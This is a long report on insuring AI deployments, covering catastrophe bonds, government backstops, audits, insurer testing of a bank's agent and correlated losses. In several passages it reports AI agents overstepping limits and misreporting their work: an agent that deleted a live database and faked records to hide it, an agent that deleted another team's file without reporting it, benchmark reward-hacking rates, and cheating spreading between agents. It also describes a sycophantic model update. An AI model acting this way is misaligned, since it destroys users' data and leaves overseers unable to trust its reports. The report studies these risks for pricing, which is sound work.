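A catastrophe bond transfers a risk to investors. They put money, say $500 million, into a fund that holds safe assets, and receive interest plus a premium. If a defined event happens within the term, usually about three years, the fund pays the insured party and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back. Because the money is already in the fund, the payout doesn't depend on the investors' finances at the time, which makes a bond more dependable than a rival developer's promise to pay.

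These bonds have mostly covered hurricanes and earthquakes. Cyber versions exist but are small. The insurer Beazley raised $140 million with one in late 2023. Matching the $20 billion pool would take more than 140 bonds of that size.

The price depends on how likely investors think the event is. If they put the annual chance between 0.5 and 5 percent, the expected loss on $500 million is between $2.5 million and $25 million a year, and cautious investors will charge for the upper end or more. If audit evidence persuaded them to lower the top of the range to 2 percent, the upper end would fall to $10 million, and continuous auditing at several million dollars a year might pay for itself. But no audit so far has produced such a range, and bond investors would probably see less of the report than an insurer that had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

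Audits would be more immediately useful in defining the event that triggers a payout. A hurricane bond can pay out when a weather station records a certain wind speed. An AI bond needs a trigger that is equally hard to dispute, such as a finding by a named investigator that a particular model caused more than $10 billion in damage. The investigator would need logs that the developer couldn't alter after the event.

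Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI catastrophe may be more closely tied to it. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. An investor who already owned technology shares would lose money on the bond and the shares at once, and so would want a higher premium.

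### A government backstop

Governments have backed insurance before when private insurers would not cover a risk. Britain created the reinsurer Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI but phase it in, because a scheme designed without loss data would be "authorized in the dark".

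CSIS prefers the layers of Price-Anderson to the terrorism scheme, which Trout and colleagues warn works as a subsidy and has made policyholders less careful. If the government pays only after the developer and the rest of the industry have lost a great deal, both still have a reason to prevent the loss. In the $100 billion example, though, the industry's layers would pay only $20.5 billion beyond the first $500 million. A developer deciding how much to spend on reducing the very worst risks would know that taxpayers would pay for most of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this charity hazard, and it exists even without a formal scheme if everyone expects a bailout. A formal backstop at least lets the government charge for the protection and attach conditions.

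The trigger would need careful wording. CSIS wants the law to specify which kinds of model failure count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers relied on policy exclusions for acts of war to dispute about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya malware. The parties settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Certification can also become a political decision. The US Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the 2002 Act.

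The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, doubt that any of this is necessary. They expect an AI insurance market to grow as the cyber market did, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But even a guarantee that is never used encourages people to take risks. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is much stronger for chatbot errors than for a $100 billion loss, because cyber insurance has grown for more than twenty years without producing a policy anywhere near that size.

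The government would use audits mainly to decide which developers qualify for the backstop. A developer could qualify only if it had passed an audit at a given level within the past year and had reported its serious incidents. Regulators could also use the findings to set each developer's charge. They would need more confidence in the findings than a commercial insurer does, because the government would take the largest layer of losses and couldn't decline to renew after a bad year.

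### Do audits make capital cheaper?

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to let investors fund frontier AI with more confidence. If investors trusted a developer's safeguards, they might accept a lower return, which would reduce the developer's cost of capital. For a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, that would be worth far more than a discount on insurance.

On a $10 billion loan, cutting the interest rate by one hundredth of a percentage point saves $1 million a year, about enough to pay for an AAL-2 audit. But nobody could detect so small a change among all the other things that move interest rates, so even if audits do lower rates, it would be very hard to demonstrate.

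The lack of full audits has not deterred investors so far. Anthropic raised its $141 billion without a full audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, and Rolfes (2026) discusses a valuation of $965 billion in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes's main concern is whether the company's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 will arrive on time. Asked about AI models going rogue, Rolfes calls it a real investment risk that grows as agents gain autonomy and could affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. An audit could help assess that risk, but delayed data centres may well matter more to the share price.

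According to finance theory, how much an audit lowers a developer's cost of capital also depends on which risks it covers. If a risk affects only one company, as a copyright suit does, investors who own many companies will pay less for that company's shares because they expect lower profits, but they won't demand a higher rate of return. They do demand a higher return for risks that would hit their other investments at the same time. An audit should therefore lower the cost of capital most if it reassures investors about catastrophes, where auditors currently have the least to offer. For copyright and defamation, it would mainly affect forecast profits.

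An audit can also bring bad news. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report appeared six days before the company filed to sell shares. If those shares traded publicly, researchers could measure how investors react to each audit by comparing the share price just before and just after it appears, as they already do with company earnings. If good findings raised the price by less than bad ones lowered it, a developer looking for cheap capital might prefer no audit.

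## What insurers of downstream businesses can see of the model underneath

The bank in the worked premium example runs its customer service agent on a model it rents from a frontier developer. When the bank applies for cover, its insurer can inspect nearly everything the bank has built around the model but almost nothing inside it. The insurer usually has no dealings with the developer.

### The bank's application

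| What affects the agent's risk | Can the bank's insurer check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's instructions to the model | Yes | Read them |
| The tools the agent may use | Yes | Inspect the settings and try forbidden actions |
| Filters the bank has added | Yes | Test the agent with the filters on and off |
| Human review | Mostly | Look at how often staff overrule the agent |
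| Past conversations | Yes, if the bank keeps logs | Read a sample |
| Failures of the finished agent | Within limits | Run realistic conversations |
| How the developer trained the model | No | The developer keeps this secret |
| The developer's internal tests | Only those it publishes | Nobody outside knows what it left out |
| Changes to the developer's safeguards | Rarely | They happen on the developer's servers |
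| Unannounced model updates | Only through their effects | The model's name may stay the same |

An underwriter with limited time should look at the agent's tools before its instructions. Trout and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Without the access needed to delete the database, the agent could not have done so, however it interpreted its instructions. They also cite a "rule of two" for permissions, under which an agent should do at most two of the following: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The bank's agent would break this rule if it read customers' messages, looked up their accounts and sent payments. The insurer could require a person to approve each payment.

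Instructions can also change after the underwriter has read them. In another case from Trout and colleagues, an AI agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and within two hours could rewrite the platform's instructions.

Insurers may not be checking even what they could. In one survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues reasonably call this gap a red flag, though the surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they don't prove that underwriters are complacent. Applicants also often fill in questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

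The hidden items can matter just as much. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models by different developers got very different results. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the developers' safeguards. Neither the bank nor its insurer can inspect those safeguards, but the researchers found the difference by testing the models from outside.

### What tests of the finished agent reveal

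For ordinary losses, the insurer often doesn't need to know what is inside the model, because a test of the finished agent counts a wrong answer about fees as a failure whether the model's training or the bank's instructions caused it.

Testing can also partly separate the two. The insurer could run 300 difficult conversations through the bank's agent, then repeat them with a different model but the same instructions and filters. If the agent fails 12 times with the first model and 36 times with the second, the choice of model matters a great deal for this job.

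Testers can also deliberately break one part of a system to see whether the rest contains the damage, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing. The bank's testers could replace some of the model's answers with false ones and count how many the filters and staff catch. If the filters and staff catch 95 percent, an upstream failure would do much less harm than if they catch 20 percent. The insurer would learn this without knowing how likely such a failure is.

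Unannounced updates are harder to deal with. If the bank runs 500 ordinary test conversations a week and the agent fails 1 in 10,000, the bank should see an average of 2.6 failures a year. An update that doubled the failure rate would raise that to only 5.2, and the increase could easily be due to chance. The bank would do better to test the agent on 500 difficult questions a week, of which it normally gets 10 percent wrong. If an update doubled the failures on those questions, the weekly count would rise from 50 to 100, and the bank would notice at once. The difficult questions are good for detecting a change, though they can't be used to estimate how many claims to expect.

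No test of the finished agent can reveal the changes the developer plans for next month or a flaw the developer knows about but hasn't disclosed.

### Where an upstream audit would help

The bank's insurer would probably see only a short version of any audit of the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. The underwriter would compare the model version and settings in the bank's application with the audit summary for that model. If the auditors tested the model with the developer's content filter on and the bank has turned it off, the findings about harmful output don't apply to the bank.

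If the settings match, the audit can add evidence to the insurer's own tests. In the earlier example, the underwriter estimated a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 and an expected loss of $267,000 after 3,000 clean conversations. Suppose the auditors confirm that the developer ran 60,000 customer service conversations on the same version and found six serious failures. Those conversations didn't use the bank's instructions or filters, so the underwriter might count each as a tenth of a test, which adds 6,000 tests and 0.6 failures. The same method then gives a failure rate of about 1 in 5,600 and an expected loss of $142,000. The one-tenth weight is a guess, but without the auditors' confirmation a cautious underwriter might not count the developer's conversations at all.

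Other findings would affect the terms of the policy more than its price. If the auditors found that the developer compares every update with the previous version and warns customers before releasing it, the insurer could let the bank accept updates without retesting. Otherwise, the insurer could require the bank to run its own tests within a week of each update. An insurer with 1,000 clients on the same model would need to read the audit summary only once.

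### Gallagher Re's complaint

Gallagher Re's June 2026 white paper, which called current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting, also covers how little outsiders can learn about the most capable models. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes the conclusion of Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock starts from Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to selected partners. Frontier models had typically been open-source, open-weight (anyone can download the weights) or fully proprietary, and Pocock calls restricted distribution a fourth category. Such a model is difficult for reinsurers because the developer has deliberately kept it from the people they rely on to evaluate it.

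The white paper also argues that benchmarks would be a poor guide even with full access. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re found five gaps:

- Benchmarks measure performance, so a model with a high score can still hallucinate or misread its instructions.
- Developers increasingly train on benchmark material, which raises scores without making models more reliable.
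- Narrow tests push developers towards similar models.
- The scores give no hint of whether many policyholders would suffer the same failure together.
- Users can type a practically infinite range of things, which fixed guardrails can't cover.

Many scores are also now close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, so the test is little help in telling good models apart.

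The argument about benchmarks is stronger than the argument about access, at least for the bank, because a bank can't build an agent on a model it can't get. If the bank were one of the selected partners, its insurer could test the finished agent through the bank's access, provided the developer's terms allowed it. Restricted models matter more to cyber insurers, who worry about what attackers could do with them. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026. It also points out that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 about as good at such attacks as Mythos.

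Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test AI systems with real-world inputs and under attack, and to repeat the tests as developers update their models. Broad testing is affordable for a large policy. Risk & Insurance reports that running the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is about 4 percent of the bank's $115,600 premium, but it could exceed a corner shop's entire premium. Pocock fears that without better tests, insurers will fall back on "scale and brand as proxies for safety".

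### Public cheating rates

Since December 1, 2026, insurers have been able to consult another public source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security start-up Gray Swan. It publishes results for 17 benchmarks and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good score without doing the work.

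*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Faisal with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

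| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and models from one developer can differ almost as much as models from different developers. An insurer that asked only which company supplies the bank's model would miss most of this variation.

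But an insurer can't treat these as claim rates, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent can cheat, and most customer service conversations offer no such opportunity. If the bank's agent cheated in 0.8 percent of its 2 million conversations, it would do so 16,000 times a year, while the worked premium assumed 200 serious failures and two claims. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and an insurer whose clients never encounter that scenario could ignore the cheating.

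Most misbehaviour also does little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4 percent) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. People probably post more often about worse incidents, so the true share of severe ones may be lower.

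Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If a bank tests one agent alone and then deploys a team of agents with a shared record, its test could reveal very little about how often the team will cheat.

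The tracker is still useful for deciding which applicants need a closer look. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) argues that cheating on minor tasks may point to trouble on important ones. An insurer could reasonably demand more tests from a bank that wanted to let Gemini 3.8 Flash make payments than from one that used GPT-6.2 Astra, but it shouldn't charge the first bank 80 times as much.

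### Usage data from the developer

The developer already knows much of what the bank's insurer wants to know about the bank. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers partner with frontier developers and cloud companies to get telemetry, meaning usage and safety data that software records automatically while a system runs. Cyber insurers already get data on policyholders' security through partnerships with cloud companies.

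The developer's servers would record the data as the agent ran, and the insurer would receive it in regular reports. These could show which model version the bank uses, how it structures its instructions, whether the developer's content filter is on and how often the developer's safeguards block a request. They could also show which tools the agent uses, how often and in what order, and whether the agent stops for human approval when it should. Trout and colleagues also suggest including anonymised summaries of what the model writes.

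The insurer could use such data to check the application, including the number of conversations, which the premium depends on. If the bank had declared that its agent could not move money, a single payment by the agent would show that the application was wrong.

Apart from the model version, though, almost everything on this list describes the bank rather than the developer. A sudden fall in blocked requests might be a sign that the developer had changed a filter, but the insurer would still know nothing about the model's training or the developer's internal tests. Telemetry mainly makes it cheaper to check things the insurer could already have checked by visiting the bank.

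The bank would have good reasons to object. Its customers' conversations contain names, balances and reports of fraud, and confidentiality duties would limit what the developer could pass on. Even without the text, a record that an agent froze an account at a certain time can identify the customer, so counts and percentages are safer. The bank may also regard its instructions as a trade secret, and its insurer probably covers rival banks. And it might worry that the insurer would use the data to raise the premium or dispute a claim.

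Developers have commercial reasons for caution as well. Detailed usage data would reveal how much each customer buys. A developer might sell the data to only one insurer, or use it to start an insurance business of its own. An insurer covering a bank that uses models from several developers would need data from all of them to see all of the bank's model use.

To gauge basic exposure, the insurer could start with the bank's bills. Under its services agreement, OpenAI charges customers who pay by usage according to its own measurements. Invoices based on those figures would give the insurer an outside check on how heavily the bank uses the model, without sharing any conversations.

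### Two models at one price

Trout and colleagues warn that the risk of adverse selection is high for AI agents because policyholders know things that insurers don't. A simple example shows when that risk is high. Suppose 50 businesses use model A and each has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, while another 50 use model B and each has an expected loss of $150,000. The insurer can see which model each business uses but not which model is riskier, so it charges everyone the average, $100,000. Assume the insurer has no expenses and each business will pay up to 30 percent more than it expects to lose.

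| What the businesses know | Without published audits | With published audits that identify A as safer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is riskier | A's users leave, and B's users end up paying $150,000 | A's users pay $50,000 and B's pay $150,000 |
| No more than the insurer | Everyone pays $100,000 | A's users pay $50,000 and B's pay $150,000 |

The first row shows adverse selection. A's users would pay at most $65,000, so they leave. The insurer is left with B's users, loses $50,000 on each and has to raise the price. In the second row, every business expects to lose $100,000 and is willing to pay that much. The market works, but a business gets no discount for choosing the safer model.

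The bank seems closer to the second row. The developer knows much more about the model than the insurer does, but the bank is buying this policy, and it knows about as little as its insurer. The evidence from Trout and colleagues that comparable models leak copyrighted text at very different rates shows that risks vary, but not that the businesses renting those models know which ones are worse.

Some businesses will know more than others. A large bank may have tested several models before choosing one, and any bank can read the complaints it receives. If ten of A's 50 users found out that they had the safer model and left, the average for the remaining 90 businesses would rise to about $105,600. The others would still pay that, so the market could survive a few well-informed customers. The bank's private knowledge is mainly about its own plans and controls, such as whether it is about to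 let the agent approve loans. An insurer can reduce that kind of adverse selection without an upstream audit by asking better questions and checking the answers.

The danger would be greater if developers arranged cover for their customers. A developer that knew its model was riskier than people thought would be especially keen to sign its customers up at the average price.

Published audit results would lead insurers to price each model separately in both rows. In the first row, this would bring A's users back into the market. In the second, it would give every business a reason worth $100,000 a year to choose A. If A's developer attracted ten extra customers this way and earned $100,000 from each, it would recover the $1 million that an AAL-2 audit might cost.

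Real audits would be less accurate. Suppose the market had ten equally popular models, five of each kind, and the auditors classified four of each kind correctly. Businesses using models rated safer would then have an average expected loss of $70,000, and the rest would average $130,000. The reward for choosing a model with a good audit would fall from $100,000 to $60,000.

Publication would also hurt a business that had built its product on B without knowing it was the riskier model. Its premium would rise from $100,000 to $150,000, and it might need months to switch. Before the audit, the shared price had in effect insured it against having picked the wrong model.

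A large insurer could eventually learn from its own claims which model is riskier. At $40,000 per claim, A's 50 users would make about 63 claims a year and B's about 188, a difference too large to put down to chance. An audit could show the difference sooner, while both models are still in use.

### Getting the money back from the developer

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If the developer's model caused the bank's loss, the bank's insurer could in principle recover its money from the developer. But the insurer gets only the rights the bank had, so any limits on those rights in the bank's contract with the developer would generally apply to the insurer too.

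The liability cap described earlier therefore applies to the insurer too. If the bank pays $60,000 a year for the model and its insurer pays a $3.01 million claim, the insurer can recover at most $60,000, or 2 percent. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded in August 2026 that OpenAI's business agreement also rules out indirect and consequential damages for both sides. OpenAI could argue that compensation the bank paid to its own customers is an indirect loss, and the insurer might then recover nothing.

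A higher cap could noticeably lower the bank's premium. In the earlier example, a $3.01 million claim occurs about once in 50 years. Suppose the developer is to blame for half of these claims, and the bank's policy is large enough to cover them in full. With a $60,000 cap, the right to recover money from the developer is worth at most $600 a year to the insurer. With a $1 million cap, it would be worth up to $10,000 a year, an eighth of the bank's $80,000 expected loss. The insurer would still have to prove that the model caused the loss.

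Copyright is the main exception. An insurer could charge the bank less for infringement claims because, under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI would bear most of the loss. But ConductAtlas lists six exclusions. OpenAI doesn't have to pay if the customer knew about the infringement, turned off safety features, or lacked the rights to the material it fed in. The protection may also not apply to trademark claims, output from another company's products, or output that the customer modified or combined with non-OpenAI products.

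The exception for combinations could matter to the bank, since a customer service agent combines a model with the bank's own software and often with other companies' products. Much would depend on whether the combination caused the infringement. An underwriter can check some of the other exceptions in advance. Keeping the developer's safety features on reduces the risk of infringement and preserves the bank's right to be compensated, so the insurer could make this a condition of cover.

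The developer's right to change the model weakens the insurer's position further. An older version of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company update its services. If an update makes the bank's agent less accurate, the bank may have no claim for breach of contract, even if it can prove that the update caused the loss. The insurer can't change that contract, but it can set conditions for the bank. For example, if the developer lets customers stay on a date-stamped version of a model, the insurer could require the bank to do so until the new version passes the bank's own tests.

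## When one model failure causes many claims at once

If 499 of the bank's insurer's other clients use the same model, one bad update could bring 500 claims in a week. Insurers call this accumulation risk. In AI it can come from a single point of failure, from a trigger that affects otherwise unconnected systems, or from interactions among large numbers of agents.

### Three ways for losses to coincide

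A single point of failure is a product or company that many policyholders depend on. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of model deployments, so at least one of them has more than a quarter of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents run on. Applications built on the models can also be single points of failure. For example, researchers found a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed sensitive customer records.

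A shared supplier can also cause losses when its model has not failed. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a framework from the cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube, reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. The model returned on July 1 with new guardrails. Few businesses can have come to rely on it in three days, but a similar order against an established model would interrupt all its users at once.

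A single event can lead to claims against businesses that have no supplier in common. If an appeals court widened liability for advice from chatbots, every bank with a customer service chatbot would face higher expected losses, whichever model it used. Trout and colleagues note that US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because insurers hadn't foreseen changes in legal doctrine. The event can also be technical, such as a jailbreak that works on every model or an attack on a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. As of July 2026, researchers had only demonstrated such attacks, and none had caused a major loss.

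Losses from interactions among agents are the hardest to map, because each agent may be working as its owner intended. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. That feedback loop did little damage, but similar loops among trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes. In the experiments described earlier, cheating also spread from one agent to its neighbours. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

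An insurer can limit its exposure to one developer by counting the clients who use that developer's models. This doesn't help against a court ruling, and it helps only a little when a client's agent deals with thousands of agents that the insurer doesn't cover.

### Two bad updates

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, banks and hospitals had to suspend work. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud outages, estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion and that their cyber policies would cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Many policies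 don't cover business lost in the first several hours of an outage, and they often have large deductibles.

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was harder to see. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to be more agreeable, and the model became so sycophantic that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. It later said that its automated tests and small user trials had looked good, that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had no test for sycophancy.

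Both companies reversed their mistakes quickly, but a quick fix limits an insurer's losses more for a crash than for a flattering model. Users can see that a computer has crashed, and the loss mostly stops when it works again. A flattering model keeps running normally, and anyone who acted on its bad advice could still sue after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

The CrowdStrike outage is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of accumulation risk. Leung and colleagues write that their concern about dependence on a few models would prove overstated if a developer's failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The outage did roughly that, although it involved ordinary software. This is reassuring for outages, but less so for liability claims, where no waiting period protects the insurer.

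### The same average loss at five times the price

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and in 199 years out of 200 it will pay no more than about $19 million. The $19 million is the 99.5th percentile of yearly losses, which European regulators use to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

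Now suppose that 500 of the clients use one model, which has a 1 percent chance a year of failing for all of them. The shared failure contributes $5 million to the expected loss. Suppose also that each client's chance of a separate loss drops to 0.5 percent, which keeps the total expected loss at $10 million. The last column of the table shows the result if the insurer lowers its estimate of the chance of a shared failure to 0.2 percent after an audit of the developer.

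| | Independent losses | Shared failure, 1% chance | Shared failure, 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 99.5th percentile | $19 million | $505 million | $12 million |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $20 million | $507 million | $210 million |
| Premium per client, with capital based on the percentile | $10,900 | $59,500 | $6,600 |
| Premium per client, with capital based on the worst years | $11,000 | $59,700 | $26,400 |

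Each premium is the expected loss plus a 10 percent annual return on the capital the insurer needs beyond that loss, excluding expenses. If losses are independent, the insurer needs about $9 million of extra capital, which costs $0.9 million a year. A 1 percent chance of a shared failure raises the extra capital to $495 million, which costs $49.5 million a year. In that case the accumulation loading would be almost 6, compared with 1.3 in the bank's premium.

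Few clients would pay $59,500 to insure an expected loss of $10,000. Leung and colleagues also argue, without calculating a figure, that a premium reflecting the largest shared loss would exceed what any client would pay.

The example overstates the price for a large insurer with many other lines of business. A reinsurer that already holds billions of dollars to cover hurricane losses could use some of the same money for a model failure, since the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. A specialist that sells only AI cover has no capital from other lines to use and would need to buy reinsurance.

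### What an audit changes

After the audit, the 99.5th percentile falls from $505 million to $12 million. This is because the shared failure now happens about once in 500 years, and the percentile does not reflect the size of losses rarer than once in 200 years. But if the model does fail, the insurer still owes about $505 million, and it would be insolvent if it had cut its capital to $12 million.

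The average of the worst 0.5 percent of years is a better measure. Shared failures occur in two-fifths of those years, which cost about $505 million each, and the rest cost only $12 million or $13 million. The average is therefore about $210 million, and the premium falls by a little more than half instead of almost 90 percent.

The 99.5th percentile also depends heavily on the annual chance of a shared failure, which nobody can measure well. It is $13 million if that chance is 0.4 percent and $503 million if it is 0.6 percent. The average of the worst years changes much less, from about $407 million to $506 million. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 0.2 percent a year would take 1,500 years of operation without a failure. An auditor can't observe anything like that, so the 0.2 percent figure would have to be a judgment based on how the developer works.

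Some evidence for that judgment would come from how the developer releases updates. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all the affected machines without trying it on a small group first, and afterwards it committed to releasing such files in stages. An auditor could check that a frontier developer also releases updates in stages. If the developer sent each update to 5 percent of customers first and caught a fault there, about 25 of the 500 clients would have claims. Staged release therefore reduces the size of some shared failures as well as their frequency, but only when someone notices the fault early. An auditor who had rerun OpenAI's tests before the sycophantic update would have seen the same good results as OpenAI.

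For other failures, the insurer can reduce the size of the loss only by depending less on one model. If its 500 clients were spread evenly over five models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the expected loss would still be $10 million. But the 99.5th percentile would be $108 million, and losses in the worst 0.5 percent of years would average about $128 million. Spreading the clients lowers that average more than the audit does, although it makes no model safer.

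Discounts for audited models could instead concentrate clients on one model. In the earlier example of two models at the same price, published audits gave each business an incentive of up to $100,000 a year to choose the safer one. If a discount persuaded another 300 of this insurer's clients to move to the audited model, a shared failure would cost about $805 million. The average of the worst years would rise from $210 million to about $330 million, but the 99.5th percentile would stay at about $12 million, so an insurer that relied on that percentile would miss the increase.

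The discount is too generous because it reflects only the client's own expected loss. Suppose a client switches from a little-used model with a 1 percent chance of failing to the audited model, which has a 0.2 percent chance. The client's expected loss from model failure falls by $8,000 a year. But the switch also adds about $400,000 to the insurer's average loss in the worst years, and holding the extra capital to cover that costs about $40,000 a year. An insurer with so many clients already on the audited model should charge this client more after the switch, even though the model is safer.

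No client would welcome a surcharge for choosing the safest model, and a competing insurer with few clients on that model could charge less. This competition would help to spread the risk if insurers tracked how many of their clients relied on each model. If they didn't, each could offer the same discount and end up with a large share of its clients on the same model.

### How much backups and quick fixes help

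Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a developer's failure might do less damage than in this portfolio. Most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another developer ready to take over, each developer runs several model families that fail in different ways, and the industry is quick to patch flaws. Trout and colleagues consider AI accumulation risk low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly.

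A backup model is most useful in an outage, when the bank's software can send customers' questions to it instead of the main model. If the main model is still responding but gives plausible wrong answers, nothing triggers the switch. The backup also needs testing. If the bank's insurer ran 3,000 conversations through the agent with one model, the insurer knows much less about how the agent behaves with another.

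Many businesses would also switch at once. Suppose three developers each handle 30 percent of all requests. If one goes down and the other two split its work, each of them must handle 50 percent more than usual, possibly within minutes. Trout and colleagues note that companies designed their current switching arrangements to protect themselves, not the whole network, and that frontier developers haven't yet matched the reliability of the big cloud companies.

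A November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen argues that AI systems that look independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) lists infrastructure, data and patterns of decision-making among the common elements. Two models in the same data centre could go offline together, and two models trained on similar text could make the same mistake about a bank's fees. An insurer that treated every client with a backup as safe from shared failures would therefore underestimate its losses.

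There is better evidence that models from the same developer differ. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a flaw in one Google model won't necessarily appear in another. But an outage of Google's servers could take all of them offline.

Open-weight models would spread the risk differently. A business that runs its own copy doesn't depend on the developer's servers, and nobody can change the model overnight. But every copy has the same flaws, and each business has to install its own fix.

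Fast patching limits how long a flaw can do harm. Trout and colleagues contrast AI with toxic chemicals, which can injure people for years before anyone sues. When developers rebuild much of their technology every few months, an old flaw has less time to build up claims. But updates also introduce flaws, as both CrowdStrike and OpenAI showed, and this argument is weaker because frequent updates create more chances for new ones.

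A bad update can be expensive even if the developer reverses it within a week. The bank's agent handles about 38,500 conversations a week. If the update raised its rate of serious failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it would have about 385 serious failures in that week. At one claim per 100 failures and $40,000 per claim, that comes to about $154,000, nearly twice the bank's expected loss for a normal year. If all 500 clients using the model were like this bank, their insurer would owe about $77 million.

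### Who could carry a shared loss

Property insurers have long dealt with hurricanes, which also cause many claims at once. Leung and colleagues explain why a model failure is harder to treat the same way. It can begin with a supplier's routine change and has no obvious scale of severity, whereas a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses and its wind speed gives a rough guide to the damage.

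They compare six arrangements by which tests of insurability each would make easier to pass. The table lists the arrangements in the order they expect them to form.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What would set it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's promise to cover customers' infringement claims | Limits some legal costs, but does nothing about correlation | A claim under the developer's terms | Developers won't accept open-ended liability |
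| Clients spread their work over several developers | Independence | An outage, a reported decline in quality or a failed backup test | The backup may exist only on paper |
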